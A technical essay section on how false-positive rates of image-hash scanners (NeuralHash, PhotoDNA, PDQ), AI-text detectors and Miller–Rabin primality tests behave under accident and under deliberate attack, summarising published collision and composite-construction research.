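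The first of the 12 collisions among portraits appeared after about 70,000 (2^16) pictures, whereas an ideal 96-bit code should need about 2^48. An equally large collection of pictures without people produced no collisions, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If pictures without people collided as often as portraits, a test of this size would find no collisions only about once in 160,000 attempts.

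Portraits collide more often because they resemble one another. If their vectors point in similar directions, many of them fall on the same side of a plane and get the same value for that bit. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked this on 30,000 pictures of each type. For pictures without people, each bit was 1 in 35% to 65% of cases. For portraits, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range.

If bit i is 1 with probability p_i, two pictures agree on it with probability

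p_i² + (1 − p_i)².

Two pictures have a 50% chance of matching on a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a 68% chance on a bit that is 1 in four pictures out of five. Multiplying these chances for all 96 bits gives the chance that two pictures share a code, provided the bits are independent. The researchers calculated from the biases they measured in portraits that the first collision should take about 2^43.5 pictures, or about 12 trillion. Bias alone therefore cannot explain a collision after 70,000.

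The bits are also not independent, especially for portraits. In portraits, 14% of the pairs of bits agreed more than 60% or less than 40% of the time, rather than about half, compared with only 0.22% in pictures without people. Multiplying the probabilities for single bits therefore greatly underestimates how often portraits collide, just as multiplying the probabilities for single photographs underestimates the risk to someone with many bursts.

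Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel express the collision rate as an effective length, the length of an ideal code that would produce the same number of collisions. For portraits it is 30.7 bits instead of 96, so two unrelated portraits share a code about once in 1.7 billion comparisons. Dwyer's search gives an effective length of about 39 bits for ImageNet. Portraits thus collide roughly 300 times as often as ImageNet pictures, contrary to what Dwyer's guess about plain backgrounds might suggest.

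Blurring made the problem worse. The researchers included blurred portraits because people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide who is in them. Heavily blurring the whole picture produced 270 collisions, but blurring only the face produced 6. A newer version of NeuralHash, which Apple has installed on Macs since around the end of 2023, produced 12 collisions among sharp portraits and more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones.

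Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results and was looking into solutions, so the only dispute is about what the collisions imply for a scanner.

### PhotoDNA at two settings

The same researchers tested PhotoDNA, which works differently. According to Steinebach's reconstruction, the software shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it computes four numbers that describe how strongly brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically. The resulting 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255, take up 1,152 bits. To compare two pictures, a scanner subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. It reports a match if the result is below a threshold.

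Microsoft has not published PhotoDNA's threshold. Steinebach recommended a value between 150 and 175, at which his tests produced no false matches and PhotoDNA still recognised around 99% of pictures after many common changes, such as compression. He warned that his tests were minimal compared with practical use. He also mentioned a claim, attributed to NCMEC, that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is below 1 in a trillion, and suspected that the figure mixed test results with mathematical assumptions.

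Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found false matches at these settings. The table gives their results for both functions, with the chance of a false match per comparison calculated from the effective length.

| Test | Collisions | Pictures before the first collision | Effective length | Chance per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, no people | 0 | none found | not estimated | not estimated |
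| NeuralHash, portraits | 12 | 70,000 | 30.7 bits | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred portraits | 270 | 3,100 | 26.0 bits | 1 in 67 million |
| PhotoDNA, portraits, threshold 150 | 1 | 130,000 | 34.2 bits | 1 in 20 billion |
| PhotoDNA, portraits, threshold 175 | 32 | 25,000 | 29.2 bits | 1 in 620 million |

These results don't contradict Steinebach's. In his larger test he compared 600 pictures with a collection of 160,000, or 96 million comparisons. Even if all the pictures had been portraits, he should have expected only about 0.15 false matches at a threshold of 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel made about 20 billion comparisons.

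A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more copies. At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA missed 18% of the near-duplicate portraits, and at 150 it missed 24%.

### From colliding pictures to flagged accounts

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate much worse results for larger collections. With 100 million portraits, they put the false-positive rate at 5.46% for NeuralHash and 16.1% for PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175. They conclude that large-scale use of NeuralHash would probably flag a substantial number of innocent users.

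These percentages measure something other than the error rate of a scanner. They give the share of pictures in a collection that collide with at least one other picture in the same collection. For N pictures and an effective length of n′ bits, that share is

1 − (1 − 2^(−n′))^(N−1).

For NeuralHash and portraits, the share of pictures that collide with at least one other is 0.06% in a set of a million, 0.55% in ten million and 5.46% in 100 million. The function stays the same, but each added picture is one more that the others can collide with. With enough pictures, the share approaches 100% for any code of fixed length, including an ideal one. A scanner compares users' photographs with a list, not with each other, so the chance of a false match per photograph is roughly L × 2^(−n′), where L is the number of entries on the list. This chance stays the same however many people use the service.

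This distinction affects how to judge PhotoDNA's figure of 1 in 50 billion. If the figure is a rate per comparison, the result at a threshold of 150 is compatible with it, because a function with that rate would produce at least one collision in a test of this size about a third of the time. At a threshold of 175, the measured rate is about 80 times that figure.

But the figure is probably a rate per picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, including that the technology misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. The number was a design target eleven years before Farid gave it to Congress as an expected error rate. With a threshold of 150 and a list of 100,000 pictures that collide with portraits as often as other portraits do, PhotoDNA would falsely match about 1 portrait in 200,000, which is 250,000 times the target rate.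 On this reading, the researchers are right that PhotoDNA misses the requirement for faces by orders of magnitude, though their percentages are the wrong way to show it.

The same conversion gives a rough idea of the risk to an Apple account. Nobody outside the project knows how many entries on Apple's list would collide like celebrity portraits, so the figure of 100,000 used here is only an illustration. With that many, each face photograph would have about a 6 in 100,000 chance of a false match at 30.7 effective bits, nearly 60 times Apple's worst case.

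With a library of 50,000 face photographs, one would expect about 3 false matches. The chance of reaching 30 is less than 1 in 10^19, so the threshold still protects this account extremely well. With 500,000 face photographs, one would expect about 29 false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 is about 43%. The protection disappears quickly once the expected number of false matches approaches the threshold. The largest library it can protect depends on the length of the list:

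| Entries that collide like portraits | Chance of a false match per face photograph | Largest library of faces with a risk below one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 in a million | about 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 in 10,000 | about 10,000 |

The risk depends heavily on how many photographs are on the list and what they show, since many people have 10,000 photographs but few have 100,000 of faces. The table also assumes that false matches are independent, and bursts of the same face would raise the risk.

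Apple's test is evidence that the illustration is too pessimistic. If one in ten of its 100 million photographs had shown faces, and each of those had a 6 in 100,000 chance of a false match, Apple would have found about 600 false matches, but it found 3. Either faces appeared in no more than about one in a thousand of the test photographs, which would be strange for ordinary pictures, or photographs of faces match the real list much less often than celebrity portraits match each other. The second explanation is plausible because CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits, while people in everyday photographs stand at all distances and angles, and abuse images are not portraits either.

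Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that CelebA is narrow and that a threshold of about 30 matches, followed by human review, can greatly reduce false alarms. They asked organisations with access to abuse images to help with a more realistic test, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper. They also say their estimates are in line with the false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals that Meta reported for 2024. But people can appeal only against decisions Meta has already made, so that rate is closer to the share of matches that are false than to the share of innocent pictures that match.

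The collision counts therefore don't support the prediction that Apple would have flagged many innocent users. But they show that a single rate per image can hide differences of several hundredfold between kinds of pictures, and Apple's safety margin was only 33-fold. Apple could have settled much of this argument by publishing the length of the list and separate rates for faces and other common subjects.

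### Detectors of AI-written text

Software that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text has the same problem, and its errors can fall on particular groups of writers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts an early test in which seven detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Later results vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. After professional editors had improved the English, the rate rose from 25% to 32% for one detector and fell from 17% to 8% for another. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026)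 cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas in which openly available detectors misjudged up to 78% of human texts, while one commercial system still worked with its false-positive rate capped at 0.5%. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes evidence that carefully developed detectors can avoid bias against non-native speakers. But a low average rate does little to protect a student whose normal style resembles AI writing, because the detector may flag one essay after another for the same reason. Waiting for several flagged essays before making an accusation would then protect that student much less than the average rate suggests.

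## The objection from attack

Bursts, portraits and formulaic essays raise a detector's error rate without anyone intending it. Security researchers object to published error rates because these rates measure only accidental errors. They argue that when someone chooses an input to cause a match, the accidental rate no longer predicts how often the detector will be wrong, and the effort and resources an attack requires matter instead.

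### Guessing

If a detector's only flaw were that it wrongly matched one picture in a trillion, at random, an attacker who could see its results would only have to keep submitting different pictures to find a false match. The chance of at least one false match passes 50% after about 700 billion pictures and reaches 63% after a trillion, or about 2^40.

Cryptographers usually want an attack to take around 2^128 tries. A computer that tested a million pictures a second would finish 2^40 tries, about a trillion, in 13 days, but would need about 10^25 years for 2^128. The standards differ because an accidental rate has to be small compared with the number of photographs people take, while a cryptographic attack has to need more tries than anyone's computers can make. At 4.5 billion uploads a day, WhatsApp's users would set off the imaginary detector by accident about once every seven months.

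Apple's figure of one in a trillion offers even less protection against guessing than this, because it is a rate for accounts, and requiring 30 matches to flag an account only multiplies an attacker's work by 30. At Apple's measured rate of 3 false matches per 100 million pictures, finding 30 matching pictures takes about a billion tries (2^30), a thousandth of the number the account figure suggests.

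Guessing does have practical obstacles. The attacker needs a new picture for every try, because a perceptual hash gives slight variants of one picture much the same code. Apple's design also hid whether a picture matched, but someone who knows codes from the list can check for matches on their own computer. Struppek and colleagues point out that anyone with enough illegal images could compute the images' codes and expect some to be on the list.

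### The distance to the nearest error

An attacker who starts from one particular picture and alters it may reach a false match much more easily than someone who tries pictures at random. A colour picture of 360 by 360 pixels is a list of 388,800 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a space of 388,800 dimensions and measure the difference between two pictures as the straight-line distance between their points. The pictures that a detector wrongly matches form a region in this space. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies an old theorem about such regions to image-recognition software.

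Suppose someone makes many noisy copies of a picture by shifting each of its numbers by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of the copies that land in the error region. If μ is above zero and below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of

−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

from an error. Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve to its left. For μ = 1 in a trillion it is about −7, so the distance is 7σ. The noise itself moves a picture much further than that. The typical distance between the original and a noisy copy is σ × √n, where n is the number of dimensions, and the square root of 388,800 is about 624. An error that random noise hits once in a trillion times is therefore about 90 times closer to most of the noisy copies than those copies are to the original.

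The reason is easiest to see when the error region is everything on the far side of a flat plane. Only movement at right angles to the plane brings a picture closer to it, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σ, however many dimensions there are. A plane that cuts off one trillionth of the noisy copies must therefore be 7σ from the original. Nearly all of the noise is in the other 388,799 directions, which don't affect the distance to the plane. An attacker who knew the right direction could move the picture straight to the plane. Under the theorem, a flat plane is the best case for the defender, because any other region with the same μ is at least as close to the typical noisy copy.

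Lowering the error rate moves the errors away very slowly:

| Share of noisy copies that match | Half of the noisy copies have an error within |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.0σ |
| 1 in 2^128 | 13.1σ |

To guarantee nothing better than an error 624σ away, the share would have to fall to about 1 in 10^84,000.

Experiments on real image classifiers fit this picture fairly well, at error rates high enough to measure. In one example from Ford and colleagues, a classifier mistook about 1 in 1,000 noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The noise typically moved the photograph a distance of 31.4. When the researchers deliberately searched for such an error, they found one at a distance of 0.189, about 166 times closer. The formula for a flat plane predicts 0.246.

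Apple's measured rate does not imply that every holiday photograph is 7σ from a false match with its list, because Apple measured that rate on different photographs, while μ is a rate among noisy copies of one photograph. NeuralHash should ignore noise, so most noisy copies of a beach photograph will keep the original's code, and the share that match a listed picture may be far below one in a trillion. If that share is zero, the theorem implies nothing about the distance to a false match. The theorem also covers only the typical noisy copy and gives no guarantee for the clean original.

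The theorem also doesn't help anyone find the error. Suppose a detector used a cryptographic hash, computing the SHA-1 code of a picture's 388,800 colour values. Raising or lowering just ten of those values by one level gives about 2^174 different pictures, and there are only 2^160 SHA-1 codes. So almost any code an attacker might want belongs to some picture that looks identical to the one they started with, but nobody knows a practical way to find that picture. A cryptographic detector's errors are at least as close to the original picture as a perceptual detector's, and it is more secure only because its errors are harder to find.

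### Finding the way

A combination lock with twelve dials of ten digits has a trillion settings, one of which opens it. A thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try all of them. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and will need at most 120 tries. A random setting has a one-in-a-trillion chance of opening either lock, so testing random settings could not distinguish the two locks.

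A perceptual hash resembles the lock that clicks, because an attacker can observe how each small change to a picture affects what the function computes. In the earlier example with three planes, a picture had sums of 3, 1 and −1 and the code 110. An attacker who wants the code 111 can see that the third sum has to rise by more than 1. After each alteration, the attacker can check whether the sum rose and how much further it has to go, which is more information than a click gives.

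If the hash comes from a neural network, the attacker does not even have to try alterations one by one. Standard software can calculate, in a single pass, how much a given output would change if each of the 388,800 input numbers rose slightly. This list of slopes is called the gradient, and engineers also use it to train networks. An attacker can use it to alter the whole picture slightly so that its code moves closer to the target, then recalculate and repeat until the codes match. Cryptographic hashes prevent this because any change to the input scrambles the code, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Image hashes lack this protection. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), two Facebook researchers, reported that with white-box access they could make one image's code exactly equal to another's for nearly every pair of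 images and every type of hash they tried, using minuscule alterations. They published this in November 2020, nine months before Apple announced its scanner.

A forged NeuralHash match does not have to look like its target, because pictures with nothing in common can share a code. Educated Guesswork considers a different hash, which is a picture shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Anything that matched it would have to resemble the target when seen from far away, which would limit the harm a forgery could do. Tolerance of small changes makes it easier to search for a match, but it does not ensure that an innocent-looking match exists. That depends on what information about the picture the code preserves, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

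### NeuralHash

In August 2021, developers found NeuralHash inside Apple's operating systems and extracted it. Within days, people had published pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. Struppek and colleagues list three programs for making such pairs that were freely available by that October. Apple replied that it would use a different version for scanning, but the attacks require only a neural network whose gradients an attacker can compute, not a flaw specific to one version. Struppek and colleagues expected an updated network to have the same weakness as long as it ran on users' devices.

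Their own experiment is the largest on NeuralHash. They used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs as a harmless stand-in for Apple's list. They then took 10,000 other pictures from ImageNet, found the code on the list closest to each picture's own, and altered the picture to try to produce that code. They counted an attempt as a success only if all 96 bits matched, and gave up on a picture after 10,000 steps.

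The attack succeeded on 90.81% of the pictures, after an average of 1,190 steps. The alterations were small. A typical colour value changed by about 4 out of 255, although the most altered value in each picture changed by about 40 on average. Most of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. In one example, a photograph of a protest march ended up with the same code as an unrelated picture.

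Dwyer's count on ImageNet implies that about one ordinary picture in 24 million matches one of 20,580 codes by accident, so the researchers should have expected 0.0004 accidental matches among their 10,000 pictures. They produced about 9,080 matches, roughly 22 million times as many. An attacker with the same success rate would have to start with about 33 pictures to get 30 matches, enough to reach Apple's threshold.

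Choosing the closest code made the task easier. If the codes behaved like random bits, a picture's code would differ from a randomly chosen target in about 48 bits, but from the nearest of 20,580 targets in only about 29. The 90.81% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who has a list of codes and can match the picture to any of them. A scanner counts a match with any code on its list, so this is the right measure for someone who has many of the codes. Someone who knows only one would probably succeed less often, or have to alter the pictures more.

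An attacker may not need the gradients. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple’s NeuralHash*, found that the function is approximately linear, meaning the effects of separate changes to a picture roughly add up. Someone who sees only the function's outputs can therefore predict what further changes will do. Their attack produced near-collisions, which would help against a scanner that accepts codes a few bits apart as matches.

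### PhotoDNA and PDQ

Defenders of older systems could reply that NeuralHash was an easy target, because it is a neural network. PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ are not. Facebook published PDQ in 2019 together with its full design. The function shrinks a picture's brightness values to 64 by 64, measures how strongly 256 different wave patterns are present in the result, and sets each of 256 bits to 1 if the corresponding pattern is stronger than the median. Such a rule jumps from 0 to 1 without passing through anything in between, so there is no gradient to calculate. (Facebook's specification warns that PDQ isn't meant to withstand attackers.)

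Prokos and colleagues got around this by estimating the slopes. Their program makes many slightly altered versions of a picture, measures how much closer each version's code is to the target, and averages the alterations, giving more weight to those that had more effect. It does not use the function's internal workings, but it does need the code of every version, so a result of "match" or "no match" would not be enough. For PhotoDNA, which Microsoft keeps secret, they used a copy that others had taken from forensic software and leaked.

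To decide what counted as a match, the researchers first compared 157 unaltered photographs with one another. They set each threshold just below the smallest distance they found, so none of the 12,246 pairs matched. Two PDQ codes could differ in up to 90 of their 256 bits and still match. For PhotoDNA, the researchers added up the differences between the 144 numbers in the two codes and allowed a total of up to 1,800.

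They then took 30 random pairs of pictures, such as a kayak and a toilet bowl, and tried to make the first picture in each pair match the second. With PDQ they succeeded on all 30, in about three hours. With PhotoDNA each attempt took about four hours on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, and the paper contains conflicting success rates. According to the text, 17 of the 30 pairs (57%) reached the threshold within 20,000 rounds. A table lists 83% (25 pairs) for what seems to be the same basic method and 90% (27 pairs) for the best of several variations. According to another sentence, every run reached an identical code, but the smallest PhotoDNA distance in the results is 342, so that sentence probably describes only PDQ.

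The 90% figure differs from the other two because it comes from an improved method. The paper does not explain the gap between 57% and 83%, and the 17 may come from an earlier set of runs. The safest estimate is that the basic method worked on between 57% and 83% of the pairs.

The thresholds are a more serious limitation. They rest on only 12,246 comparisons, which were not independent, so the accidental rate at these settings could easily be 1 in 4,000 pairs, too high for any real scanner. The PhotoDNA threshold, a total difference of 1,800, is also loose. Because a code has 144 numbers, that total corresponds to a straight-line distance of at least 150 and usually more, so some of the matches would have failed at the setting of 150 to 175 that Steinebach recommended. Closer matches were possible but made the pictures worse, and PDQ codes could be made identical only by adding heavy visible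 noise.

More recent work has largely removed these doubts about PhotoDNA. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description of the function that gives the same codes as the leaked copy on a large set of test images. The function has usable gradients and is piecewise linear, so within limits its output changes in proportion to changes in the picture. The code depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so an attacker can change a pixel's colour without affecting the code as long as the sum stays the same. The researchers used these properties to give a picture exactly the same code as a chosen target. Their attacks succeeded in all or nearly all cases and took seconds or minutes on a laptop.

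The table compares these results with how often false positives occur by accident. The accidental rates for NeuralHash and for exact PhotoDNA codes are estimates from the tests by Dwyer and by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel.

| Task | Accidental matches | Engineered matches | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash: match any of 20,580 codes exactly (Struppek and colleagues) | about 1 in 24 million pictures | 90.81% of 10,000 pictures | 1,190 steps on average |
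| PDQ: come within 90 bits of one target (Prokos and colleagues) | none in 12,246 pairs | 30 of 30 pairs | about 3 hours |
| PhotoDNA: come within 1,800 of one target (Prokos and colleagues) | none in 12,246 pairs | 17 to 27 of 30 pairs | about 4 hours |
| PhotoDNA: match one code exactly (Deryck and colleagues) | at most about 1 in 20 billion pairs of portraits | all or nearly all | seconds or minutes |

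The exact PhotoDNA match has the lowest accidental false-positive rate in the table, but it also has the fastest attack. A ranking by accidental rate would have placed it as the hardest task to forge. This is good evidence for the researchers' claim that accidental rates do not predict how difficult an attack is.

### What a failed attack shows

The effort an attack takes is also a flawed measure, because it depends on how clever the attackers have been so far. Prokos and colleagues also tried to train a neural network to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, planning to attack the imitation and use the results against the real functions. This failed on all 30 pairs for both functions. Another general-purpose method, which moves a swarm of candidate pictures at random and favours the better ones, matched 1 of 30 pairs for PhotoDNA and 11 of 30 for PDQ. A company that had tried only these two methods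 might have concluded that PhotoDNA was nearly impossible to fool.

An attack success rate is therefore a lower limit on what attackers can do, and it tends to rise. In 2023 the best public attack on PhotoDNA took hours and usually only came close to the target code. Three years later the best attack took minutes and matched the code exactly, although the function had not changed. A company can measure an accidental rate once and expect it to hold while the function, the list and the kinds of photographs stay the same, but nobody can promise that an attack will keep requiring as much effort without a mathematical proof.

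The same problem has misled people who build defences. Ford and colleagues looked at several published defences for image classifiers. These had seemed to work because they flattened the gradients, which left the usual search with no direction to follow, but better searches found that the errors were still there. As a quick check, the researchers suggest testing whether a defence also lowers the error rate on pictures with random noise, and treating it as suspect if it doesn't. These methods failed that check. A defence that passes may still fail against a good attack.

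### Attacking the list

Prokos and colleagues also describe a way to get ordinary users flagged without altering the pictures on their phones. The attacker picks a lawful picture that many people share, such as a political campaign image, then slightly alters an illegal image so that its code matches the campaign image's. The attacker gets the altered image to an organisation that collects codes for the list. The staff see that the image is plainly illegal and add its code. Anyone who then sends the campaign image sets off the detector.

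A test on ordinary photographs, run before the list changed, would give no warning of this. The false-positive rate averaged over all photographs would hardly change either, although the rate for that one picture would go from 0 to 1. Apple's rule that two organisations under different governments must supply each code would have made the attack harder, because the altered image would have to get into both collections. Flagging an account would also take 30 matches, so the attacker would have to prepare 30 campaign images that the same people were likely to keep.

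Prokos and colleagues worry more about surveillance than about false accusations. If a match in an end-to-end encrypted service sends the company a copy of the picture, someone who can manufacture matches can choose which private pictures the company receives. An attacker who worked at the company or had broken into its systems would learn who had sent the campaign image and when. Struppek and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a government spreads doctored pictures on social media and uses the matches to identify members of a political movement. In both cases the harm occurs as soon as the detector reports a match, whatever a human reviewer later decides. For a system like Apple's, the harm depends much more on how well the later checks work.

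### Hashes built to resist attack

None of this proves that a perceptual hash must be easy to fool, because the designers of NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ were mainly trying to recognise copies. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and add the doctored pictures to the training material, so that it learns to give them the right codes. Struppek and colleagues expected this to make NeuralHash harder to manipulate. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), which presents a hash for recognising AI-made pictures, claims that adversarial training alone makes both forged matches and evasion extremely difficult, even for an attacker who has the network's full weights.

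Given how the attacks on PhotoDNA improved, a claim of this kind needs either years of failed attacks or a proof. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a proof in *CERTPHASH*. During training, their method calculates a limit on how far any small alteration could move a picture's code, and penalises the network when altered pictures could end up with one another's codes. Afterwards, a separate program checks which pictures are provably safe. For alterations of up to 8 levels out of 255 in each colour value, the program certified 95% of the test pictures against forged matches, compared with none when the network had ordinary adversarial training. The zero means only that the program could not rule out successful attacks on the adversarially trained network, not that such attacks succeed.

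The guarantee is an advance because it covers every alteration within the limit, including those nobody has thought of yet. But an attacker trying to cause a false match has no reason to stay within the limit. In the attack on NeuralHash, the most heavily altered value in each picture moved by about 40 levels on average, five times as far as the guarantee would allow. Someone hiding an illegal picture has to keep it recognisable, but a forger only needs a picture that the victim will keep, and people keep plenty of grainy, badly compressed or oddly coloured pictures. The forger can also discard a picture that doesn't work and start from another. Limits on the size of an alteration are therefore more realistic for evasion than for forgery. Yang and colleagues also report that their hash withstood practical attacks outside the certified limits, which is encouraging, but this result again covers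 only the attacks they tried.

Resisting both kinds of attack at once is difficult because a hash must give the same code to a wider range of altered copies to stop evasion, while keeping other pictures out of that range to stop forgery. Much of the recent work concentrates on evasion. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), for instance, examines PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash but does not cover forged matches. In *Double Down on Defense* (2026), Sun, Kim and colleagues strengthened eight neural-network hashes, mainly by comparing several randomly disturbed versions of each pair of pictures and taking the majority verdict. This cut the success rate of white-box evasion from 98.6% to 11.8%. To check that the stronger hashes would not produce more false positives, they measured how often unrelated pictures matched by accident,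 but they did not test targeted collisions.

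## Error bounds that hold for every input

Yang and colleagues could certify their hash only against small alterations. Cryptographers have detectors with tiny error rates that hold for any input, including one that an expert designed to fool them. The probability of error comes from the detector's own random choices, as with the clerk's secret table of labels, so an error rate of one in a trillion can hold even under attack.

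Cryptographic software relies on an error bound that holds for every input when it tests whether a number is prime. The history of that software shows how programmers can lose this guarantee while still claiming it in their documentation.

### One round of the Miller–Rabin test

A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, and a composite number has others. Encryption often needs primes that are hundreds of digits long, and finding the divisors of a number that size usually takes too long. Programs therefore use a quicker test that accepts every prime but occasionally also accepts a composite, which is a false positive.

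The most common choice is the Miller–Rabin test. Schoof (2008), in *Four primality testing algorithms*, traces it to M. Artjuhov in 1966 and credits Michael Rabin with the 1976 probabilistic version. The test uses arithmetic modulo n, which keeps only the remainder after division by n. If n is prime and a is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then a^(n−1) has remainder 1. When n is prime, the only remainders whose square is 1 modulo n are 1 and n − 1 (also written −1).

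To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd. It picks a random number a between 1 and n − 1, called the base, and computes the remainders of

a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), …, a^(2^(e−1) × d),

each of which is the square of the one before. It accepts n if the first remainder is 1 or if any of them is −1. A prime always passes, because squaring the last remainder gives a^(n−1), which is 1. Working backwards from that 1, each remainder must be 1 or −1, so either a −1 appears somewhere or every remainder is 1. If n fails, it is certainly composite.

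Take n = 91, which is 7 × 13. Since 90 = 2 × 45, the program only has to compute a^45 mod 91 for a base a. Base 2 gives 57, which proves that 91 is composite. Base 10 gives 90, which is −1 mod 91, so the program wrongly accepts 91. Of the 90 possible bases, 18 lead to this mistake.

### Why at most a quarter of the bases fail

Each base modulo 91 corresponds to a pair of remainders, one modulo 7 and one modulo 13. Of the 90 nonzero bases, the 18 that are multiples of 7 or 13 always prove 91 composite, which leaves 72 other bases.

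For 91 to pass, a^90 must be 1 modulo both 7 and 13. Modulo 7, this holds for all 6 nonzero remainders, because 90 is a multiple of 6. Modulo 13, it holds for only 6 of the 12 nonzero remainders, because 90 is a multiple of 6 but not of 12. This leaves 6 × 6 = 36 bases that 91 passes. For any product n of two different primes p and q, where p is the larger, at most half of the nonzero remainders modulo p qualify. This is because n − 1 equals (p − 1) × q + (q − 1), which can't be a multiple of p − 1 when q is smaller than p.

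For each of these 36 bases, a^45 is 1 or −1 modulo 7, and 1 or −1 modulo 13. The program accepts 91 only if the two signs agree, which happens for 18 of them. Base 4, for instance, gives 64, which is 1 modulo 7 but −1 modulo 13, so the program rejects 91.

Halving the 72 bases twice leaves a quarter of them. If n has three or more different prime factors, all of the signs must agree, which alone cuts the share of bases that pass to a quarter or less. Repeated prime factors reduce the share further, apart from a harmless exception at n = 9. *On a Modification of the Agrawal-Biswas Primality Test* (2018) gives a proof along these lines that one round with a random base wrongly accepts any fixed odd composite with probability at most 1/4.

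With t independent random bases, the false-positive probability is at most 4^(−t). Forty rounds give a bound of 2^(−80), or about 1 in 10^24. This bound holds even if an attacker knows every line of the program and spends years designing a number. The program draws new bases for each test, so earlier verdicts give the attacker no information about the next draw, whereas verdicts from the clerk's permanent table do give information about the bases used next.

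### Two rounds instead of forty

Forty rounds take time, and a program that generates its own primes can manage with far fewer. It draws random odd numbers until one passes, and most random composites have many fewer misleading bases than 91 does. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, calculated how often this procedure returns a composite. For b-bit numbers and t rounds, one of their bounds is

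b^(3/2) × 2^t × t^(−1/2) × 4^(2 − √(tb)).

For 1,024-bit numbers and three rounds, this comes to less than 2^(−89). The worst-case bound for three rounds is only 1/64.

The default number of rounds in OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source encryption library, came from a table based on such estimates and was meant to keep the error rate below 2^(−80). Larger random numbers need fewer rounds, so the default was 27 rounds for numbers below 150 bits and 2 for numbers of 1,300 bits or more.

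The average-case figure is the probability that a number that has passed is composite, while the worst-case figure is the probability that a composite number passes. The two are easy to confuse, especially since 4^(−t) is an upper limit on both when the candidates are random, which *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* proved for numbers of every size. If a malicious server sends only composites, the worst-case limit still holds, but every number that passes is composite, whatever error probability the table of rounds gives.

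### Composites built to pass

*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined what encryption libraries do when an attacker supplies the number being tested for primality. This can happen in Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. One side often supplies the numbers for the exchange, including a prime q whose size determines how hard it is for an eavesdropper to recover the key. If q is secretly a product of two primes of similar size, the eavesdropper can attack each factor separately. For a 256-bit q, this takes about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128.

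The researchers already knew how to construct composites that reach the quarter bound. If x is odd and 2x + 1 and 4x + 1 are both prime, the product of those two primes reaches it. For example, x = 3 gives 91. A 2,048-bit number of this form passed OpenSSL's two default rounds with probability 1/16, which is at least 2^76, or about 8 × 10^22, times the documented rate of below 2^(−80). This result is consistent with the theorem, which allows a probability of up to 4^(−2), or 1/16, for two rounds. OpenSSL's documentation stated that its figure was for random composites, but the researchers found no warning in it about numbers from an attacker.

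Other libraries did worse, because their bases were not random in the way the theorem requires.

| Library | How it chose bases | Documented error rate | Highest error rate achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | at random, 2 rounds for large numbers | below 2^(−80) | 1/16 |
| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | from a generator with a constant starting state | 4^(−t) | 100% for up to 15 rounds |
| Mini-GMP 6.1.2 | from a fixed formula | 4^(−t) | 100% for up to 101 rounds |
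| JSBN 1.4 | at random from the primes below 1,000 | below 2^(−t) | 100% |
| LibTomMath 1.0.1 | the first t primes | 4^(−t) | 100% |
| Cryptlib 3.4.4 | the first t primes | none | 100% |
| Java 10 | at random, plus a second kind of test | below 2^(−t) | none found for numbers of 100 bits or more |

If a library always uses the same bases, an attacker only has to find a composite that passes the test with all of them. François Arnault published a method for this in 1995. Each base restricts which remainders the composite's prime factors may have, and the attacker combines these restrictions and searches for primes that satisfy them all. Choosing bases at random doesn't prevent the attack if they come from a short public list. JSBN, a library for web applications, drew its bases at random from the 168 primes below 1,000, and researchers built a 4,279-bit composite that passes with all 168.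 At least three quarters of all possible bases would have exposed that number as composite, but none of those bases were on JSBN's list.

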